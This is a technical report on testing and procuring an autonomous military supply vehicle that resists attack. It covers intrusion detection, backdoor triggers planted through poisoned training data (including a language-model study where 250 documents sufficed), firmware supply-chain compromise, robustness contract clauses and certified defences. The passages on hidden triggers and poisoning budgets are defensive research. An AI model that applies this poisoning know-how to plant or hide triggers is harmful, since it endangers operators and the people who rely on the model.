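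The researchers recorded ten minutes of driving. Halfway through, they replaced the speed and steering commands being sent to the drive software with unrelated data from a motion sensor. The robot still received the operator's commands but could no longer follow them.

A computer recorded 33 signals ten times a second, including commanded and actual speed, motor current and battery charge. Software scaled each signal to a common range and arranged the readings as a small image. A convolutional neural network, a model often used to recognise pictures, learned to distinguish normal images from those recorded under attack. An optional filter accepted a result only after three consecutive readings agreed. The researchers trained the network on half the data and tested it on the other half.

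| Method | Readings per decision | Accuracy | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 98.2% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Neural network with filter | 1 | 99.2% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Neural network with filter | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bag of features, an older method | 1 | 94.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Support vector machine, an older method | 1 | 91.2% | 0% | 15.5% |

The perfect score is based on few trials, since half of five minutes of normal driving gives only about 150 test images of ten readings each. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 2%, a test of that size would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. That rate would mean 48 false alarms on the example vehicle's 40-minute journey.

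A more serious doubt is that the network could have learned partly to distinguish early readings from late ones, because all the normal driving was recorded before the attacked driving. Battery charge presumably fell over the ten minutes and the motors may have warmed up, and the network received both signals. An independent tester could easily check this by making a new recording with the attack at the beginning.

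The test also covered only one robot and one rather crude attack. An attacker who sent plausible driving commands instead of unrelated sensor data would probably be harder to detect, because the commanded and actual speeds would still agree. In its publicity, the University of South Australia (2023) credited the algorithm with 99% success in "preventing" attacks, but the paper measured only detection. Buyers should ask whether a supplier's figure is for detection or prevention.

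### How a hidden trigger survives testing

Poisoned data can make a model worse overall, which ordinary tests would probably reveal, or give it a hidden trigger, which is much harder to find. Suppose an attacker adds an orange marker to some training images of deep mud and changes their labels to gravel. Training adjusts the model to match its labels, so it learns to recognise mud in general but to label it gravel when the marker is present. The model passes the supplier's tests because the test images do not contain the marker. If the enemy later puts an orange marker beside a bog on the supply route, the model could label the bog gravel and the vehicle could drive into it.

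If a fraction $q$ of test scenes happens to contain the trigger, the chance that $n$ scenes include at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a million and there are 10,000 test scenes, the chance is about 1%. Keeping the test images secret from the supplier does not help, because those images also lack the trigger.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main ways to look for a trigger in a finished model. One searches the model's learned values for statistical oddities, but works poorly on large models. The other works backwards to reconstruct an input that causes the wrong answer, which is more effective but takes a lot of computing. Misleading shortcuts that models learn from untampered data, such as associating cows with grass, complicate both methods. The programme, run by the US intelligence community's research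 agency IARPA, found no reliable way to remove a trigger without harming the model's normal performance.

Triggers that work only some of the time can be even harder to detect. In one trial on 12 language models with weaker triggers, detectors that had scored perfectly on strong triggers did much worse, and in the worst case did little better than guessing. An unreliable trigger is still useful to an enemy who can place a marker on every supply run, because it does not need to work every time.

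### How much data the attacker has to control

The closest match to AlphaTruck's camera model is in *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which poisoned models that perform the same kind of task, labelling every part of a road image. With 5% of the training images altered, the trigger made a model mislabel 85% to 93% of the targeted pixels, depending on the type of attack. One attack made the model label pavement as road, an error similar to labelling mud as gravel. Even with 20% of the images altered, the main attacks lowered one model's score on clean images only slightly, from 0.632 to no lower than 0.626, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

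The attackers did not need to know the model's internal details, but they had to change both images and labels. A subcontractor who labels one image in 20 for the supplier would control enough data for such an attack. The triggers in these tests were added to the images digitally, so the results do not show how well a printed marker would work beside a muddy track.

Backdoor attacks have had lower success rates when the trigger is a physical object. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, altered 10% of the training data for a lane-detection model. This poisoning lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 75.0% to 74.2%. Patches of mud inserted into stored images shifted the detected lanes with a 74% success rate. The rate was 57% for real traffic cones, tested on 100 images from closed roads. The lower rate suggests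 that tests on stored images may overstate success in the field, although the two tests used different objects.

An ordinary object can trigger an error planted through poisoned training data. In *BadDreamer* (2026), researchers poisoned up to 5% of the additional training data for a model that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. The intended trigger, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, set off the planned error in 86% of cases, compared with 25% for a rider in blue and 31% for a yellow bicycle. Testers who try many ordinary objects might therefore see the error, though less often, without finding the exact trigger. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), altering five training demonstrations, a tenth of the total, was enough to make a robot arm drop items when a common workshop object was in view. Without the trigger, the arm completed up to ten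 out of ten tasks.

However, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 altered documents planted a trigger in language models of very different sizes, while 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number mattered rather than the share, in a language model that operates other software, though its attack needed at least 750 poisoned examples. If perception models behave the same way, a supplier cannot weaken the attack by adding clean images. The road-image experiments do not show whether they do, because the number and the share of altered images rose together.

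Spot checks give limited protection. Suppose that 250 of 100,000 training images are poisoned and an inspector examines 1,000 at random. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned image is about 92%, but if the inspector recognises only one poisoned image in 20, the chance of finding the attack falls to about 12%. That recognition rate is plausible, since a general image-and-language model that Liao and colleagues tried as an inspector flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud.

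Specialised screening tools do better against crude attacks. In a comparison in *RPP* (2026), they caught 86% to 100% of images with a simple stamped pattern but wrongly flagged 3% to 23% of clean images. Five of the tools caught less than a quarter of the images from a subtler attack that leaves the labels correct.

### Suppliers and updates

Tampering can also happen outside the training data. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a malicious simulator that planted a trigger in software trained by reinforcement learning, without changing the rewards. The trigger still caused harmful behaviour after the researchers transferred the software to real robots. A developer who trains a planner in somebody else's simulator therefore has to trust that simulator as much as the training data. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a robot with a camera and lidar reached its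 goal safely unless it met a printed patch on the floor, which made it turn, stop or drive straight on, as the attacker chose.

Enemies already attack the distribution of military software. In July 2025, hackers broke into the servers that deliver "1001", firmware (software built into a device) that adapts consumer drones for Russian military use. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, the hackers displayed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the terminals' distribution system. The developers said the firmware was intact but advised operators to disconnect. SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer* reports that almost 200,000 drones have this firmware.

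According to an analysis on a Tufts University site, the terminals supposedly received regular updates from the developers' servers, apparently to keep the firmware from civilians and Ukrainians. This arrangement also gave whoever controlled the servers a route to terminals across the network.

A digital signature would protect the example vehicle against part of this threat. The supplier signs each update with a secret key, and the vehicle installs a file only if the signature matches. An attacker who changes the file can recalculate a simple checksum but cannot produce a matching signature without the key. However, a signature cannot keep a server running, and if the supplier unknowingly signs a poisoned model, the vehicle will accept it.

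### Evidence for each route

A tester can hang a net over a ditch, send the vehicle towards it 50 times and count the failures, but no equivalent test exists for a trigger nobody has identified or a port the enemy has not yet opened. The experiments on Tor and on poisoned models also began with the enemy already inside the network or the data, so they do not show how often an enemy gets that far. The ranking's 50% chances of success for intrusion and tampering are therefore still guesses.

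For these routes, the buyer needs records and access tests as well as driving trials:

| Route | Evidence to ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Attempts to send, alter and repeat commands without the keys | What an enemy can do with a captured controller |
| Onboard network | Trials with one component under the tester's control; detection and false-alarm rates in normal driving | Attacks unlike those in the trials |
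| Maintenance ports | Attempts to connect without permission; a log of every connection | Misuse by an authorised technician |
| Suppliers' software | A list of all components, with their versions and origins | Tampering at the original source |
| Model updates | Proof that the vehicle rejects unsigned, altered and outdated files | A trigger in a correctly signed model |
| Training data | A record of who collected, labelled and changed each batch; screening results | Subtle poison from a trusted source |

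Records of origin allow the supplier to find every model that used a suspect batch of data. Without them, the only safe response to a dishonest subcontractor may be to withdraw the whole fleet. The records do not prove that data is clean, however. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin with monitoring in service, because no single safeguard is sufficient.

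Driving trials are still needed to find out what happens after an attack succeeds or an alarm sounds. A detector that spots a false brake message within a second is of little use if the vehicle then waits in the open for a command that the enemy is blocking.

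## Writing a robustness requirement that can be tested

An annex to the European Defence Agency's white paper defines robustness as the ability of AI systems to maintain the level of performance their developers intended "under any circumstances". Every buyer would like that, but no finite test could establish it. Suppose the example vehicle completes 1,000 runs under attack without a failure. At 80% confidence, the tester can conclude only that its failure rate is below

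$$1-0.2^{1/1000}\approx 0.16\%$$

and only for the attacks and terrain that those runs included. More runs lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

A single failed run disproves the claim, and a tester can make any vehicle fail by digging a deep enough pit. A buyer could therefore reject any vehicle, and the supplier would reply that nobody meant the words literally. The definition also lets developers choose the intended level of performance, which they could set very low.

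The annex suggests measuring robustness by recording delays, errors and deviations, introducing errors and simulating attacks, but it gives no amounts for any of these. Some of its other entries are easier to test. It measures resilience by the average time a system takes to recover from an incident, and it limits model correctness to nominal conditions within the operating domain. A buyer can make a robustness requirement testable in the same way, by limiting the conditions it covers and attaching numbers.

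### What published requirements contain

American cyber security requirements used to have a similar problem. According to the Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022), testers kept finding the same serious weaknesses in almost every system because the requirements documents set no contractually binding levels of performance. The guide offers model wording for ten attributes, such as controlling access and recovering lost functions, and lists what the buyer has to fill in. For access control, this includes who may use the system, under what conditions, from where and how.

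*Operationalizing Cyber Survivability Through Requirements Decomposition* (Coen and Benn, 2026) shows how to make such wording testable for US Marine Corps systems. One general clause requires a system to be able to shed functions that are not critical to the mission or safety. The tailored version requires it to do so automatically, in a set order, within five seconds of detecting an overload or a verified cyber attack. On the example vehicle, this might mean switching off a video recorder to keep the driving computers running.

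A tester can time five seconds, but timing starts only when the system detects the attack, so a system that fails to detect it can't violate the clause. The buyer also has to limit how long detection can take.

Coen and Benn's guidebook leaves numerical thresholds to the programme manager, because they depend on the system and its mission. One Marine Corps programme adapted 90% of its cyber specifications from a draft of the guidebook. That programme is still at an early stage, so nobody knows yet whether the method produces systems that survive attacks better. The guidebook's clauses also deal only with cyber security, so they would not cover a physical trap such as a net over a ditch.

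No public contract seems to set a numerical level of adversarial robustness for a military ground vehicle, though unpublished ones may well do so. The Joint Staff could publish its model wording because it is generic, and the guide warns that tailoring it to a real system would probably make the text classified or otherwise restricted. The Joint Staff had reviewed more than 340 requirements documents by 2022. The public can therefore read the templates but few of the thresholds, and cannot tell how many of those thresholds are formally classified. Some secrecy is sensible, because an enemy who knew that a vehicle raises the alarm at a position error of 10 m would try to keep the error at 9 m.

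### The parts of a testable clause

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues that engineers should write a performance requirement and attach the operating conditions under which it must hold, rather than write robustness as a separate requirement. In war, those conditions include an attacker. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends stating what the attacker knows, what kind of access they have and how large a change they can make.

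A complete clause has seven parts, and leaving one out gives the supplier an easy way to pass.

| Part | What the buyer states | What a supplier could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and operating domain | Load, terrain, light, weather, how far the operator may drive | Test on a dry track at noon |
| Attacker and budget | What the enemy knows, can reach and can spend | Test against one small sticker |
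| Measure of mission performance | The result that users need, such as delivery of the load | Report the detector's accuracy instead |
| Allowed loss | How much worse than an undisturbed run is acceptable | Count a three-hour journey as a success |
| Probability and confidence | How often the vehicle must succeed, and how sure the tester must be | Show one good run |
| Behaviour past the limit | What the vehicle does when an attack is too strong | Let it drive on without knowing where it is |
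| Time to detect and report | How soon it raises the alarm, and to whom | Leave the operator to discover the attack from the wreck |

The tester must be free to combine an attack with bad natural conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports simulations in which a perception system failed completely when an altered stop sign coincided with severe sun glare, and small changes in the sun's height had a large effect. A supplier who is allowed to choose the time of day for the test can avoid such cases.

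CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, calls for systems to detect anomalies, determine their cause and report enough facts for a person or another program to limit the damage. A presentation from INCOSE (2025), an association of systems engineers, advises monitoring the system rather than the adversary. This suits a vehicle whose router may shut down in hot weather, because the operator mainly needs to know that the link or the position is unreliable, whether or not an enemy caused it. SERC (2021), an American systems engineering research centre, lists both accuracy and timing as things to test. Without a limit on false alarms, a vehicle could meet any time limit by raising the alarm constantly.

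### A clause for the supply vehicle

With illustrative figures, the clause could read:

> Under each of the six listed threats, at the budget in the table, the vehicle shall deliver a full load over a 10 km off-road route within 60 minutes in at least 90% of missions. The tester shall show this at 80% confidence for each threat separately. The operator may drive at most 1 km per mission. The vehicle shall report an attack within 10 seconds after the attack first affects the driving or, if the attack produces a false position, before the position error exceeds 10 m. It shall raise at most one false alarm in 20 undisturbed missions. When it cannot rely on its position estimate, it shall stop safely.

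| Threat | Attacker's budget (invented, illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Satellite-navigation jamming | No usable satellite signal anywhere on the route |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | A false position that starts at the true one and moves away at up to 1 m/s |
| Objects or markings that mislead the perception model | Two soldiers, one night and 50 m² of net, cloth or paint; a passable way round must remain |
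| Dazzling or false returns to cameras and lidar | One laser within 100 m, aimed at the vehicle for up to 30 seconds |
| Intrusion through the radio link or onboard network | Control of one onboard component, except the motor and brake controllers |
| Tampered training data or updates | 250 altered images in one batch of training data, and a matching marker on the route |

The jamming budget specifies an effect instead of a transmitter, so it stays valid when the enemy changes frequency. Requiring a passable way round rules out the five-metre pit across the only track. The last two rows assume that the enemy has already compromised the system. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience*, note that many ordinary tests can be run by changing the system's surroundings, but resilience tests require changing its internal state. The contract therefore has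 to give the tester access to the onboard network and a way to insert altered images into the supplier's data. The figure of 250 comes from experiments on language models and is only a placeholder.

The words "each" and "separately" prevent a vehicle from meeting the requirement on its average across threats. A vehicle that arrives in 98% of missions under five of the threats but in only 50% when the enemy hangs nets averages exactly 90%, which would meet the required rate if the clause allowed averaging. The enemy would then use nets, and the vehicle would fail in half its missions.

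Confidence of 80% means that a vehicle whose true arrival rate is below 90% has at most one chance in five of passing the test for that threat. A vehicle built to achieve exactly 90% will usually fail, so the supplier has to aim higher. The confidence level and the required arrival rate also determine the number of test runs.

An undisturbed journey takes 40 minutes, so the clause allows a loss of 20 minutes. However, a vehicle that always drives at 10 km/h would also pass, because it arrives in exactly 60 minutes. To close this loophole, the buyer should add a limit for undisturbed runs, perhaps 45 minutes.

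The tester has to measure the 10 m error with separate equipment that the attack does not affect, because a successful spoofer makes the vehicle's software report a wrong position with high confidence. Setting the limit in metres also covers slow attacks. If the false position drifts at 1 m/s, the error reaches 10 m in ten seconds. At 0.1 m/s it takes 100 seconds, and the error after ten seconds is only 1 m, which is hard to tell from ordinary inaccuracy.

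### Stopping safely and being easy to stop

If the buyer required only that the vehicle stop safely whenever it is uncertain about its surroundings, a vehicle that never left the depot would comply. So would one that stopped for every net, shadow and flicker of light. That vehicle would probably do very well in safety tests, but an enemy could halt it by hanging a net over flat ground, then send a drone to destroy it.

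The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the right behaviour in one situation is often wrong in another, so a complete requirement has to cover both situations. In its example, a robot arm must not touch objects but must also pick up a tool. Engineers may try to resolve the contradiction by listing the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace.

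A rough calculation shows when stopping is the better choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicle detects a net and cannot tell what is under it. Let $h$ be the chance that the net hides a ditch. If the vehicle drives on, a hidden ditch destroys it half the time, so the expected loss is $0.5h$. If it stops, a drone destroys it 20% of the time. Stopping is better only if

$$0.5h>0.2,\quad\text{that is,}\quad h>0.4$$

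The enemy controls $h$. The enemy can stop a vehicle that always halts at nets without digging any ditches, but has reason to dig a ditch at every net if the vehicle never halts. The tester therefore has to use both harmless nets and real traps, and the supplier must not know which is which.

The arrival requirement discourages needless stops, because a stopped vehicle counts as a failure unless it resumes and arrives within 60 minutes. If an operator needs three minutes to check the pictures and clear each stop, the vehicle can stop six times and arrive on time, but a seventh stop would make it late. Two soldiers could cause seven stops by hanging seven nets in a night.

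*Measuring Robustness*, a British training card made with Dstl, suggests that a system under attack should switch to a predefined safe mode or refer the problem to human operators. If the enemy is also jamming the radio, operators cannot help, and a vehicle waiting in the open is vulnerable. The buyer could define a safe stop as backing up to the last cover the vehicle passed, which requires only a short-range record of its own movement. The vehicle should resume by itself once it has recovered its position, because an enemy can block a restart command. On a cleared path through a minefield, or close to friendly troops, an immediate halt is probably still right. The clause can set different behaviour for different parts of the route.

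### A stricter clause for the armed variant

For the gun, the safer default is usually to hold fire. A wrongful engagement here means a shot at a person or object outside the targets that the operator has authorised. An illustrative clause could read:

> Under each of the six listed threats, the armed variant shall commit a wrongful engagement in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to deceive or subvert it, shown at 95% confidence. It shall cease fire within one second if the link drops, if its position data is unreliable, or if anyone changes the gun's mode without authority. Under the same attacks, with the link working and the position data reliable, it shall still engage at least 80% of authorised targets.

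The requirement needs its last sentence because a gun that never fires would satisfy the others. The rate is per attempt rather than per mission because the enemy decides how many attempts to make.

In the earlier ranking, misleading objects succeed half the time, and one success in 20 leads to a wrongful engagement. That is 2.5% of attempts, 25 times the limit in the clause. With 40 attempts in 1,000 runs, a variant exactly at the limit would average one wrongful engagement in 25,000 runs. Twenty vehicles that each make one run a day would complete that many runs in about three and a half years. Whether that rate is acceptable is a decision for senior officials and lawyers, who can at least base it on a specific figure.

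A clause that says "never", as some will want, has the same defect as one that says "under any circumstances", because no test could show that a vehicle meets it. Even showing a rate of no more than one wrongful shot in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without one, and most of those would have to be simulated.

A rate per attempt also understates the danger of a hidden trigger, which could affect the whole fleet at once. The buyer should add a rule that one unexplained wrongful engagement suspends automatic target selection on all vehicles.

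### Pixel changes or real objects

Researchers often limit the attacker by how much each pixel of an image may change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, for example 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This limit is exact, and a computer can check thousands of images against it overnight. For small models, it is sometimes possible to prove that no change within the limit alters the model's answer. Such a proof is the closest thing to robustness "under any circumstances", but it applies only to an extremely narrow set of conditions.

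A soldier beside the track cannot adjust individual pixels. A net that fills a tenth of the picture may change every pixel in that area by far more than the 8 steps the pixel test allows, so passing that test is almost no evidence that a model can handle nets. The acceptance clause should use limits on real objects, such as 50 m² of material and one night's work, because they describe what the enemy can do. These limits are harder to test consistently, since the wind moves the net and two testers will hang it differently. Pixel tests are still a cheap way for the supplier to find weak models early.

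### Component scores or mission outcomes

A supplier can measure a perception model's accuracy before the vehicle is built, and a poor score helps to locate a fault, but the score does not show whether the vehicle will deliver its load. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025), one image classifier's accuracy fell from about 95% to 56% under attack. A vehicle with that classifier might still arrive every time if its lidar detected the same obstacles, or never arrive if the remaining errors all occurred at one ditch.

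Beling and Standard make the same point about their own requirement templates. The templates measure components, and they inform an evaluation of resilience only when combined with other test data. SERC (2024) recommends that contracts require the supplier to break high-level performance specifications down into lower-level ones, while the government supplies the mission and the threat. For the example vehicle, acceptance should depend on the 90% arrival rate, and component scores should serve as milestones. If the supplier misses a milestone but the vehicle passes the mission tests, the buyer has reason to investigate but not to reject the vehicle.

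### Named attacks or a general duty to resist

A fixed list of attacks lets the supplier estimate the cost and the tester prepare, but it also lets the supplier train the model on exactly those attacks. The classifier that fell to 56% rose only to 69% after its developers trained it on attacked images, because the test used attacks that the training had not included. A second model rose from 23% to 60%, and both remained far below their scores on clean images.

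*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses in the US, suggests moving away from testing against "static, well-defined exploitation requirements". It gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions 2–0 at the video game Dota 2. Within days of the program's public release, some opponents had learned to beat it consistently. For attacks on learned models, the study proposes defining robustness as the computing power or data an enemy needs to develop a working attack.

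That measure depends on the skill of whoever plays the enemy, so it is hard to use as a pass mark. A general duty to "resist attack" is worse, because the supplier cannot price it and a court could hardly enforce it. The example clause takes a middle course by fixing the type of attack and the budget but leaving the method to the tester. Coen and Benn's guidebook similarly specifies what to test and lets testers choose their tools and techniques.

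Even a well-chosen budget will not cover every later attack. Porter and colleagues recommend comparing how fast an enemy develops new attacks with how fast the defender can counter them. Suppose the enemy finds a new way to fool the vehicle every 30 days. If the supplier takes 15 days to deliver a remedy, the vehicle is vulnerable half the time, and if the supplier takes 30 days, it is always vulnerable. The contract should therefore set a deadline for remedies that includes testing. It should also fix their price, because the original supplier may be the only one able to do the work once the vehicles are in service.

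## Protective measures and how to check them

To meet the two example clauses, the supplier has to build protection into the vehicle, and the buyer needs evidence that it works against an enemy who has studied it. No single measure covers all six threats.

| Measure | Threats it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked examples | Objects and markings; dazzling, in part | Attacks unlike those in the training |
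| Mathematically guaranteed robustness | Small image changes and patches; some versions cover tampered training data | Anything larger than the stated limit, such as a big net |
| Cross-checking of sensors | Spoofing, dazzling, false returns | One cause that misleads several sensors |
| Navigation without satellites | Jamming and spoofing | Featureless or altered ground; attacks on the lidar |
| Jam-resistant antennas | Jamming; spoofing, in part | Many jammers at once |
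| Run-time monitors | Dangerous effects of all six | Attacks that mislead the monitor too |
| Human takeover | Objects and markings; spoofing | A jammed link, blinded cameras, short warning |

Intrusion and tampered updates also call for digital signatures, access tests and records of origin.

### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, software searches for the small change $\delta$ that causes the largest error $\ell$. It then adjusts the model's learned values $\theta$ to reduce that error:

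$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The method lowers accuracy on clean images, those that have not been attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary models. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the 186 models labelled 46.7% of attacked images correctly on average. On clean images they scored 73.1%, 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same design.

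Suppose an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. If the enemy attacks a share $a$ of the images, the trained model is better overall only when

$$46.7a+73.1(1-a)>81.6(1-a),\quad\text{that is,}\quad a>15\%$$

In the illustrative ranking, the enemy tries to mislead the perception model on only 4% of runs. But mislabelling a hidden ditch does far more harm than mislabelling a bush. The buyer should therefore compare the two models by how many missions they complete, with and without nets on the route.

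The pixel limit $\varepsilon$ does not represent the way a net changes an image, so the supplier can also train the model on photographs of real nets, over both ditches and level ground, labelled as unknown ground. The model still cannot identify what lies under a net, but the planner can make the vehicle slow down or go round it.

Varied training data helps some defences much more than others. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, retrained several programs that find and remove patches in images. Against one type of patch left out of the training, the score for detecting people rose from 4 to 71 out of 100 with one program, but only from 18 to 22 with another. The buyer should therefore ask for results on types of attack that the supplier did not train on.

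### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because the testers designed their attack for a model without it. One program that Zheng and colleagues tested smooths any part of an image with unusually sharp texture, because adversarial patches tend to look like this. An attacker who knows about the program can design a smoother patch, and researchers call this an adaptive attack. An enemy who captures a vehicle can find out its defences, so the buyer cannot count on keeping them secret.

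Attackers have broken many published defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that stronger attackers had broken most of the rule-of-thumb training methods proposed by then. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) found that simple attacks made with full knowledge of the system easily broke most defences that clean patches out of an image. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences for language models.

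In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence program, SAC, but had little effect on another, PAD. However, PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, in which time the example vehicle travels 125 m. PAD also tended to mistake people for patches when the researchers photographed printed patches with a phone. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring defences for autonomous systems on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and use of resources. PAD would fail on real-time capability.

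Testing with adaptive attackers is now established practice, though far from universal. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses two adaptive attacks and reports the worse result as its main one, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks that account for the defences in use. Reporting the worst result is right, but a determined enemy could still do much more damage than either of two tested attacks.

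The buyer should give the red team the defence's design, code and learned weights, and require at least one attack designed specifically for that defence. The red team's attack software also needs testing. A working attack that is allowed to repaint the entire image will defeat any model. If the software fails this test, it is faulty, and its earlier failures to defeat the model are not evidence that the defence works.

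### Randomised smoothing

A mathematical guarantee avoids this contest because it holds for every attack within a stated limit. Cohen and colleagues' version of randomised smoothing works with any image classifier. The software makes many copies of the image, adds enough random noise to each copy to mask a small deliberate change, labels them all and returns the most common label.

Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change as long as the attacker's change has a size below

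$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

$$R=0.125\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.32$$

The formula follows from a worst case. With only two labels, a change $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst possible model has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The share of copies with the correct label then falls to

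$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of size 0.2 lowers the share from 90% to 68%, and a change of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the correct label loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

A visible patch is far outside this limit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values. A patch that alters 1% of them by 0.5 each has size

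$$\sqrt{1{,}505\times0.5^2}\approx 19.4$$

which is 60 times the guaranteed radius. Altering a single value by 0.5 is already too much. Stronger noise does not solve the problem, because a radius of 19.4 at the same probabilities would need $\sigma$ to be about 15, or noise 15 times as strong as the difference between black and white.

Cohen and colleagues measured the same trade-off on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.5, they could guarantee the correct label for 49% of images, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3.0, they could guarantee it for only 12%, and accuracy on clean images fell to 44%.

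Smoothing also takes time, because the software has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Even if 100 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/100}\approx93\%$. A camera model like AlphaTruck's, which labels 24 images a second, would have to label 2,400 a second to process 100 copies of each.

This guarantee is of very little use for the supply vehicle. It covers faint changes to the camera data, but an intruder who can alter that data has no reason to keep the changes faint. Other methods prove robustness by analysing the network itself, but they still work mainly on small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, tests on three small-image datasets.

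Guarantees also exist for poisoned data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing to training labels that an attacker has changed. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) counts an answer as certified if no poisoning within a set limit can change it. The example clause assumes 250 altered images, so a guarantee that covers fewer would not meet it.

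### Guarantees against patches

Chiang and colleagues proposed the first guaranteed defence against patches in 2020. Most of the recent ones hide parts of the image. PatchCleanser, for example, places a blank square over the image in a series of overlapping positions, so that at least one position hides the patch wherever it is. If all the covered images get the same label, that label is correct, because at least one of them shows no patch.

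If the labels differ, the software takes each image whose label differs from the majority and adds a second square in every position. If the first square hides the patch, the correct label stays the same wherever the second one goes, but a wrong label changes once the second square covers the patch. The method therefore returns the correct label, provided the model recognises the object in the clean image under every pair of squares. Testers check this condition on clean images with known labels, and the share that passes is the certified accuracy.

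The condition is hard to meet, for example with traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used 36 squares to cover parts of each image, which gives 666 combinations to check. With ordinary training, the method certified only 4.8% of the images, because a square over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits. Training the model on covered images raised the figure to 60.0%.

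The same model reached 85.7% against actual patches, all of them digital. These patches were designed for the undefended model, so an attacker who knows the defence could lower the figure, though never below 60.0%.

Other results come from ImageNet. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy for correct labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees an alarm instead of a correct label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can also certify some images that already contain a patch.

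| Method | Images | Patch, share of image | Guarantee | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | Correct label, but the proof is incomplete | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, tested by Lyu and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | Correct label | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, tested alongside MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | Correct label | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | Correct label | 39.5%; 15.6% if the certificate must also work on the attacked image |
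| HiCert | ImageNet | 2% | Alarm if a patch causes a wrong label | 82.0% |
| PatchCleanser with training on covered images | Traffic signs | 2.4% | Correct label | 60.0% |

CertMask's theorems prove that a set number of squares, six in the main tests, cover each possible patch position, but not that the final vote returns the correct label. The vote selects a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. If a patch leaves the correct label on seven of 36 covered images and produces one wrong label on the other 29, no label appears exactly six times, so the wrong one wins. Until someone closes this gap, the buyer should treat the top figure for correct labels, 75.5%, as a test result rather than a guarantee.

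HiCert's higher figure comes with false alarms on 48.6% of the clean images that the model labels correctly. At 24 images a second, that is about 12 false alarms a second. A simpler version of the same idea certified 69.3% with false alarms on 16.0%, still far too many for a vehicle to stop at each one.

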